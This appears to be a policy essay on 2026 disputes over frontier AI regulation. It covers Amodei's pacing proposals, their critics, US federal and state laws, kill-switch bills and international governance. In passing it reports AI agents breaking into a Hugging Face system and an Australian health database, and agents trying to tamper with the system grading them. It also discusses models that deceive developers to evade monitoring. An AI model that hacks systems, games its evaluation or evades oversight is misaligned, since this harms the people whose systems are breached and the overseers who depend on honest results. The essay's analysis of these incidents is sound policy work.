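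Milei's economic arguments do not address loss of control. He said that dystopian scenarios make no economic sense because demand will naturally keep pace with rising output. But demand could keep pace while an AI agent broke into the systems that run a power grid. Amodei and Bengio are worried about whether a system will do as it is told, which Milei's figure on how many people work does not measure.

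A broader version of the analogy leaves out jobs and relies only on earlier technologies having turned out well despite the fears. Suppose each of Milei's four examples had the same unknown chance *p* of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that all four would turn out safely is (1 − *p*)^4, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is as high as 53 per cent, so four successes rule out very little. A hundred successes would make it hard to believe that *p* was above 3 per cent, but 3 per cent is still a high risk of an irreversible disaster. The past would also look reassuring whatever the risk, because nobody would be alive to look back on a technology that had killed everyone.

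The steam engine is also an odd example for opponents of preventive rules to cite, because it turned out well with licences and inspections. Boilers on American steamboats kept exploding, so in 1852 Congress required federal inspectors to test them under pressure and to license the engineers and pilots. Explosions still happened, including one on the *Sultana* in 1865 that killed more than a thousand people, but the rules did not stop steam power from spreading.

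### Who gains from the warnings

Vice President JD Vance said on 14 September that it felt "a little bit weird" for frontier companies to beg the government to regulate them, and that this looked to him like a Trojan horse. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes him to mean that large firms want terms that favour them over their competitors. David Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025 of regulatory capture "based on fear-mongering".

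Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. That is a journalist's impression and proves little. Stronger evidence is that people with different interests give the same warning. Bengio doesn't run a frontier developer, and the July statement was also signed by employees of Google and Meta, companies that new rules written to suit Anthropic would hurt.

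Amodei could also have had a financial motive for the September essay, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists "marketing ploy" as one reading of the essay but chooses to take Amodei at his word. The shares began trading in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. Amodei repeated his warning on 30 November, after the sale, so promoting the sale could not have been his motive then. He still has a large stake in the company, so he could have had other financial motives.

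Opponents also have interests. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down, and Meta has models to release. If motive is a reason to ignore Amodei, it is also a reason to ignore Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg. It is sensible to give no weight to what any company says about its own good intentions and to look at the remaining evidence, including a break-in that the victim disclosed first and outside investigators examined.

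A more awkward charge is that Anthropic believes its own warnings and keeps building AI anyway. Liron Shapira, a safety commentator quoted by Albergotti, thinks the company makes it acceptable for everyone else to build AI. Amodei answers that a careful leader pulls its rivals towards better practices. But if Shapira is right, the case for rules is stronger, because even the most worried developer won't stop by itself.

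### Defenders with better tools

Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay that governments and companies should use AI to strengthen society's defences against people who misuse it. On this view, slowing development delays those defences as well as the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) partly agrees, calling well-built AI systems likely to be "among our best tools" for defending against careless or malicious ones.

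Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, made a related argument to the Security Council, though he does not oppose rules. He said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source tools so that control would not stay in a few hands, and he warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions. He also suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, which would be a binding rule if a state enforced it.

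Faster AI progress helps defenders only if they can use it to fix flaws sooner. Suppose a hospital's software supplier gets each new model six months before attackers have anything as good, and needs four months to find and fix the flaws it reveals. The supplier finishes two months before attackers catch up. If AI progresses twice as fast and attackers' models are still behind by the same amount of progress, attackers catch up in three months. Unless the supplier also works faster, its customers are vulnerable for a month.

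Andreessen's side can reply that better models also write fixes faster. That is true, but the hospital still has to install those fixes without interrupting its work. The defender has an advantage in this example because a restricted release gives it the model first, which faster development alone would not do.

The argument is even weaker when the risk is loss of control, because the defensive tool may have the same fault as the system it guards against. A developer that uses one model to watch another has to trust the first. But opponents have a fair point about the past. If Amodei is right that stopping in 2023 would have taught researchers little, then they learned some of what they now know about controlling AI only because development continued.

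### Policing a pause

Even people who accept the danger may think a pause would fail because reckless companies would cheat and overtake the careful ones that obeyed it. Senator Ted Cruz made a similar point about countries, saying that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. Slowing down alone in a race with China is a real problem, and the July statement concedes that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

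But that concession is why the employees asked for the tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi complains that opponents tend to ignore the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down now. Amodei isn't asking for a pause either. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", for much the same reasons opponents give.

Amodei instead wants a speed limit on AI development. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

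If each model has to wait before it can help to build the next, the waiting period caps the number of generations in a year:

| Waiting period | Most generations a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Training takes time as well, so the real numbers would be lower. The limit would hinder a developer somewhat even now, because its researchers would have to work with an older model for two or three months. It would matter much more if AI began to build its successors quickly, which is when Amodei wants it to take effect.

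A ban on certain uses of AI inside a company would be harder to enforce than a ban on releasing a model, because inspectors can't easily observe them. The exception for safety work adds to the difficulty, because an agent that improves a company's monitoring software may also be speeding up its next training run, and the company has an incentive to call the work safety. Opponents have a strong argument here, but it concerns enforcement and doesn't dispute the danger.

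### From September to December 2026

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday, 12 September, and some of the earliest critics wanted him to go further. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said the essay "doesn't go nearly far enough" and called for a pause on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). His colleague Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that he could turn off his models, now and in the future. Lieu's request directly addressed the third premise, which few of the later replies did.

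Trump answered on Monday that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China (AP, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In the fuller text published in Business Today's *Don't kill the Golden Goose*, he added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things.

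This is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. If it was right to stop Anthropic from doing something potentially bad, then it is sometimes right for the state to restrain a developer before any harm has happened. Trump rejects a standing rule for when officials should do so. The advocates' case depends on whether someone can stop a dangerous system in time. A president can do that if he happens to notice the system and agrees that it is dangerous, but the next president might not notice or agree.

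Zuckerberg disputed the second premise in his reply on Tuesday. He said each company had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace, because people won't use agents that ignore their instructions and because harm brings "significant liability" (AP, 2026). Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months for safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same. He also said that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that set models apart (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

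Zuckerberg was mostly talking about a different failure from the one Amodei described. Amodei fears harm to strangers that far exceeds a company's own value, and neither lost customers nor lawsuits can make a company pay for harm that large. The two men are closer on recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg said that committing most computing power to serving people, rather than to a race for self-improving AI, was one of the best ways to develop the technology safely. Huang, by contrast, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

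China's government objected to another part of the essay, in which Amodei asked for tighter limits on the chips China can buy as well as cooperation with Beijing. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Silicon Valley of sowing fear and betting on confrontation, and the state newspaper Global Times called the plan a Cold War playbook. Neither response addressed whether anyone can control advanced AI.

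At the Security Council the following week, Michael Kratsios said that worries about controlling AI didn't justify halting work on it or setting up international bodies to restrict it. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies' leaders were right to tell governments that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes both men. Kratsios didn't call the worries unfounded. He rejected a pause and a global body, while Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators, a slower pace and common tests.

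The accord of 29 September took up something like Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. On 30 November, a few weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress, he asked Congress for the rest. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his outline includes mandatory tests, a government power to block models, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, risk assessments before training or internal use, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing its models further. He also answered two of the opponents' main alternatives. He wrote that liability should stay but isn't enough alone, and that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

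His own company, Anthropic, put further frontier releases on hold until it got better at detecting misuse, but it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier the same month, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfavorable response to Amodei's proposal outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. The proposal gives officials a defined administrative process to follow before they block a model, which is more than Anthropic got in June. But a process can't guarantee good judgment, and Le Pogam's objection would apply to any regulator with the power to block models.

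Safety advocates doubted the plan for the opposite reason. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the plan but thinks a company could write its risk reports to satisfy the letter of the law, and says embedded evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access the companies promised. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks careful developers can build such systems safely, so he and Casar disagree about whether any proof of safety could be good enough.

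## United States: federal policy and the dissent from it

Casar's ban and Amodei's waiting period would both need an act of Congress, which has never passed a law regulating frontier AI. Federal policy has come mostly from executive orders, which tell agencies how to use powers they already have. An order can't impose a new duty on a company or cancel a state law unless Congress has authorised it, and the next president can revoke it without Congress.

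### What the president's documents order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It directed agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal of American dominance in AI. The order cited economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI free of ideological bias. It didn't claim that frontier AI was safe or mention catastrophic risk.

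The order also called for a plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Under the plan, agencies were to find federal rules that held AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend discretionary AI money. The plan's main rationale was global competition. But it also warned that the most powerful models might soon create new risks in hacking and weapons, and it called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office known under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test frontier models for those risks.

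In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Trump argued in the order that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, that some states make companies build ideology into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

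The first two reasons have little to do with California's SB 53, which exempts start-ups from its heavier duties and doesn't dictate what models output. The order's example of ideology was a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which mostly covers how businesses use AI. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the administration's campaign, which had stalled in the courts by June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

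The administration sent Congress its own plan for a national law on 20 March 2026. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, praised the plan for opposing a new federal AI regulator and leaving oversight to existing agencies. The plan also backs regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. McGarry (2026) welcomed the plan the same day in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, written for a taxpayers' lobby group. The article presents it as an alternative to a view of technology "myopically obsessed with safety".

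The reasons given in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, mainly concern cybersecurity and the theft of American technology. Besides setting up the voluntary 30-day access scheme, the order directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Slaughter and May report that the White House nearly issued the order in May but pulled it over concerns that it would be a "blocker" to innovation. The final version cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

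In October, shortly after the White House Accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The choice suggests the White House now sees frontier AI partly as a security problem. But only a statute could give the force the power to fine or license developers.

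### Light-touch policy in practice

Officials have restrained developers more than these documents suggest. In June they took Anthropic's Fable 5, which the government had helped test, off the market and pressed OpenAI to limit its next model. Slaughter and May call the June order and the export directive "a marked departure" from the administration's earlier approach.

They also report concerns that these decisions depend on a few officials and their personalities. Amazon reportedly raised its worries about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

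Some supporters of the light-touch policy are unhappy too. Londono warned in the Washington Examiner that if the administration panics at every advance in AI, "it can't be said to have much of a policy at all".

A developer that can lose its product overnight isn't lightly regulated, even if the government rarely takes a product away. That remains true even if, as Trump's defenders could say, he objects to standing rules and not to emergency orders against a particular danger.

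### Federal preemption and the vote of 99 to 1

Congress can use federal preemption to set a ceiling, which state rules may not exceed, or a floor, which they may add to. It can also bar states from regulating something while making no federal rule of its own.

House Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws in 2025. Their budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, would have frozen most of these laws for ten years. The Senate's version made the freeze a condition for certain broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Congress also rejected an attempt to put preemption in the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

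The vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter freeze with Ted Cruz and then abandoned the deal. Once the freeze was certain to lose, even Cruz voted to remove it. Some of the 99 senators who voted for removal may therefore not support state AI laws, but the result does show that the freeze's supporters couldn't hold a majority together, even though their party controlled the Senate and the bill needed no Democratic votes.

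The argument for preemption is better than that vote suggests. In *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the R Street Institute says states should not regulate large frontier models beyond their borders, because this affects interstate commerce. A developer sells the same model in all fifty states and can't sensibly train a separate version for each. California's law therefore governs how a company treats a model that Texans use, though Texans had no vote on the law.

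That is a good reason for Congress to act, but a weaker one for a judge to block a state law. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bars the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The court refused to strike down a law merely because it changes how companies operate elsewhere.

State legislators resented the freeze because Congress was offering nothing in its place. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues listed deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs among the dangers of AI. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* argues that any new freeze will probably need to include substantive federal rules to have a realistic chance. Opponents of both state and federal rules may therefore have to accept federal ones to get rid of the state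 ones.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

The three state frontier laws are close copies of each other, and all use California's thresholds for computation and revenue. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Three states therefore treat loss of control as a real risk in law, though Trump has called the fear of it a hoax.

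Besides its safety framework, a large developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. The main differences, most of which come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
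| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the act | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Local AI rules | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |

Illinois's audit rules address some of the gaps in the White House Accord. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any serious departure from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor mostly checks whether the developer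 has followed a framework the developer itself wrote.

From January 2027, a large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement about its ownership and paid a fee. Of the three states' main duties, this looks the most like asking for permission, but it is closer to registration than licensing because the company doesn't have to prove that anything is safe.

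California's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and Illinois's might not have either. Illinois requires a developer to report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to bring out such behaviour is exempt. OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with the system grading them, but they did so in a test designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether the duty would apply.

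All three laws let a company comply by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent, which weakens the complaint about conflicting rules. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if it also requires outside audits. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws already amount to a national standard in practice. OpenAI has endorsed this route to a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

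Michigan and Massachusetts have also considered similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says Connecticut's narrower law focuses on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

These laws have some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares all three. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Opponents usually cite that speed as a reason to have no rules, but Bailey cites it as a reason to start with transparency requirements rather than detailed rules.

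*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes a similar case for SB 53. It treats the law as a way out of what is essentially the Collingridge dilemma, because it requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. The report also says California needs better ways to check what companies tell it and better information about serious incidents. One author now works for Anthropic and one adviser for OpenAI, which isn't unusual in this field.

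### Bills before Congress

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft that offered states the kind of trade LawAI had described. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop models, but they could still regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months.

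The draft was tougher than any state law in some respects. Its fines ran to $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day breach could cost a company $90 million, compared with $1 million in California. But the audits and disclosure duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft, and the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

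Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It places heavier duties on larger developers and sets national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road".

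The two sponsors have since come to disagree about preemption. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws that are weaker than the bill. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

The disagreement affects whether New York could keep its 72-hour reporting deadline, because the June draft gave companies 15 days to report most serious incidents. A federal ceiling would override New York's deadline. Under a federal floor, New York could keep it, and a company operating nationally would have to meet it. The strictest state would then set the standard for everyone, which the technology industry wants preemption to prevent.

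The AI Kill Switch Act is also a federal bill, though Slaughter and May count it among the more than 1,800 AI bills in state legislatures. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it in the House on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a developer to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Developers would also have to report major incidents (Qazinform, *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation*).

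A similar bill has divided Senate Republicans. John Kennedy of Louisiana wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but his AI Emergency Button Act would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's objection is to a loose definition, and a threshold like the one in the state laws would answer much of it.

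A week later, Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Kennedy and Obernolte don't want to go nearly that far, so the supporters of these bills can't be counted as one majority for regulation.

### The new Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. From January they will have at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

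That poll is weaker evidence of opinion on frontier models than it seems. People who dislike a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills or water supply, which a law on catastrophic risk would not address. Better evidence comes from a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center earlier in the year, in which 65 per cent of Americans, including 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But AI regulation covers everything from deepfakes to hiring software, and people who want more of it may not support a particular bill.

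Opposition to binding rules is much more the administration's position than the country's. Congress has twice refused to override the states, and most of the president's own voters probably disagree with him on the general question. The dissenters include Republicans such as Kennedy, Moran and Obernolte, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists Illinois's bill as "broadly bipartisan". More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Moran co-chairs.

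It is harder to blame Trump alone for the lack of a federal law. Neither party passed one when it controlled Congress, and lawmakers who agree that AI needs rules still disagree about what they should say and whether states may go further. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker wants federal requirements for testing and monitoring, but only if they build on what states have done, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

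The president could still veto a bill that Congress passed, and Londono expects this to keep any new law light. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators even to bring most bills to a final vote, since ending debate usually takes 60 votes.

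Trump would probably veto a licensing law or Sanders's ban. A veto of a bill like the FRONTIER Act is less certain, because he said in November that he wanted moderate rules and his own plan asks Congress for a national standard. He would have more reason to sign the version that overrides state laws than the one Trahan is writing. Democrats could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to block. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects social media companies from lawsuits, but Congress overrode him.

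## Opposition to international rules, and what states have signed

The Trump administration has more freedom to reject international rules than domestic ones, because Congress can override a veto but can't make a president join a treaty or accept an international regulator. The administration also argues differently against international rules, objecting less to their cost than to who would write them.

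The sovereignty argument starts from the idea that people who make a law should answer to the people who must obey it. Voters can remove a national legislature but not the staff of an international organisation. Governments that never face a real election also have a say in such organisations, and may use them to hold back a rival or spread censorship. On this view, states should share what they learn about AI but make their own laws.

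### Vance in Paris, Kratsios in New York

At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement, as Stan (2026) recounts in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. About 60 countries signed, including China and India. The statement set out non-binding aims, such as making AI inclusive and sustainable.

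Britain didn't sign either, but it complained that the statement wasn't clear enough about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The two refusals don't show a shared position, because Britain wanted international governance to be more practical, while the other government wanted less of it.

Vance defended sovereignty in his speech, but he also asked for international regimes that would encourage AI and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. A European law on models sold in Europe is also an exercise of sovereignty, so on that principle Vance can call the law foolish but not illegitimate.

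Michael Kratsios argued against international regulation of AI at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He added that Americans' representatives would legislate and regulate for Americans, and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people." He said the United States was instead taking steps such as testing new models with their developers and coordinating repairs to software flaws.

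So his argument doesn't count against national rules. If Congress may regulate AI for Americans, sovereignty gives it no reason to refuse.

At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Read literally, this would rule out a world regulator and also any treaty, even one that the United States had helped to write and that only American officials enforced on American companies.

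### The UN's existing powers over AI

The UN's AI bodies have little power so far, and neither can give orders to a state or a company. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, along with a Global Dialogue on how to govern it (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The dialogue is a series of meetings at which governments, companies and others discuss the panel's yearly report.

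The United States nevertheless voted against the panel when the Assembly approved its members in February 2026. Only Paraguay also voted against, while 117 countries voted in favour, including American allies in Europe and Asia. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a major overreach. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

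The panel has two Chinese and two American members, according to Newsday. China could still influence the other 36, but Lovelace's objection is less convincing because the panel has no authority to cede.

Kratsios made a better version of this argument when he told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as Anews quotes him. That drift could start at the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, where the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. An understanding could become a technical standard, which a national regulator could then write into its rules without asking the legislature.

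Something similar happens in banking. A committee of central bankers and supervisors that meets in Basel agrees on how much capital banks should hold. Its agreements have no legal force, but national regulators turn them into binding rules, often without a new vote by elected politicians. American regulators have, however, delayed or changed Basel standards they disliked. A government that wants to keep its independence can therefore do so, but officials can achieve the same result as a treaty with much less public debate.

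The Security Council is different because it can bind every UN member. France, which called the September meeting, argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Council set a precedent in 2004 with a resolution, sponsored by the United States, that required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups.

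The United States has a veto on the UN Security Council, so the Council can't impose AI rules on it. India and Argentina have no veto, which gives them better reason than Washington to worry that a few powerful governments will write rules for everyone else. Pakistan raised this worry at the September meeting without rejecting rules. Its foreign minister said that he took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*).

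### Harm that crosses borders

The September meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that the OpenAI agent had breached a government health database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

That case is a problem for anyone who wants each country to legislate alone. Australia can make it a crime to break into its computers and stop OpenAI from selling to Australians, but it can't send inspectors to OpenAI's offices in California to check how the company contains its agents. The US government could, but it answers to American voters, who suffer little when an agent enters an Australian database.

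Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard would cost American developers 2 billion dollars a year and prevent 6 billion dollars a year of expected damage worldwide. If a quarter of that damage would fall on Americans, roughly their share of the world economy, the safeguard would save them 1.5 billion dollars a year, less than it costs. A Congress that legislated only for Americans would reject it, even though the world as a whole would be 4 billion dollars a year better off with it.

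Other countries would gain $4.5 billion from the safeguard, and the United States needs only a little over half a billion to come out ahead. The others could therefore offer it something in return, such as better access to their markets or safeguards of their own. But each would prefer that another country make the offer, which is one reason governments negotiate such deals together.

Defenders of the sovereignty argument can correctly reply that a deal of this kind doesn't need a global regulator, because governments can promise each other to pass certain laws and then enforce those laws themselves. Such a treaty is hard to describe as foreign rule, since each elected government chooses to join and can usually leave. Under the US constitution, the president needs the agreement of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, a larger majority than most American laws need.

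The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the US Senate approved by 83 votes to none, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Each country made its own rules for its own factories, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join.

Opponents also have a good precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, while the United States had already given up its own. A frontier AI treaty that nobody could verify would have the same defect, which is a strong argument against signing one before verification is possible. It is also a reason to fund work on verification, which governments have no grounds to oppose based on sovereignty.

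The most important binding treaty on AI so far requires little of developers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed it under President Biden. It binds only states that ratify it and leaves them considerable freedom in how they apply its principles to private companies.

Exchanging knowledge, which Kratsios supports, would help in some of these cases. If American officials had learned of the Australian breach promptly, they could have told their counterparts in Canberra. But as with the incident channel with China, officials can pass on only what companies choose to tell them.

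Small countries have a further objection. National legislation works best for a country that has developers to regulate or a market that developers need. Barbados has neither, so even an excellent law there might not change any frontier model. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Opponents can answer that small countries have little influence over most technologies, and that they could copy or join forces with a larger regulator such as the EU. That would protect Barbados better, but the EU would have written most of the rules.

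### Reading the Carolina Principles

Before G20 ministers met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, a White House official said Washington would press member countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's advice, three weeks later, that other governments should legislate for their own people. He could say that they should give the job to existing agencies, but a sovereign government may decide it needs a new one.

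The G20 ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* on 2 September. The text refers throughout to "emerging technologies" and doesn't mention AI. It has no clause against new AI regulators, although TechRepublic reported in its headline that the G20 had backed an American push to avoid them. A longer ministerial statement that accompanied the principles does discuss AI, but it also contains nothing against new regulators.

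Most of the 24 principles concern research funding, testing and adoption. Three matter most to the dispute over binding rules:

- Governments aim to apply existing sector rules to new technologies "where appropriate", in order to "govern their use".
- They aim to focus any new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address".
- They aim to consider the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption "among other factors".

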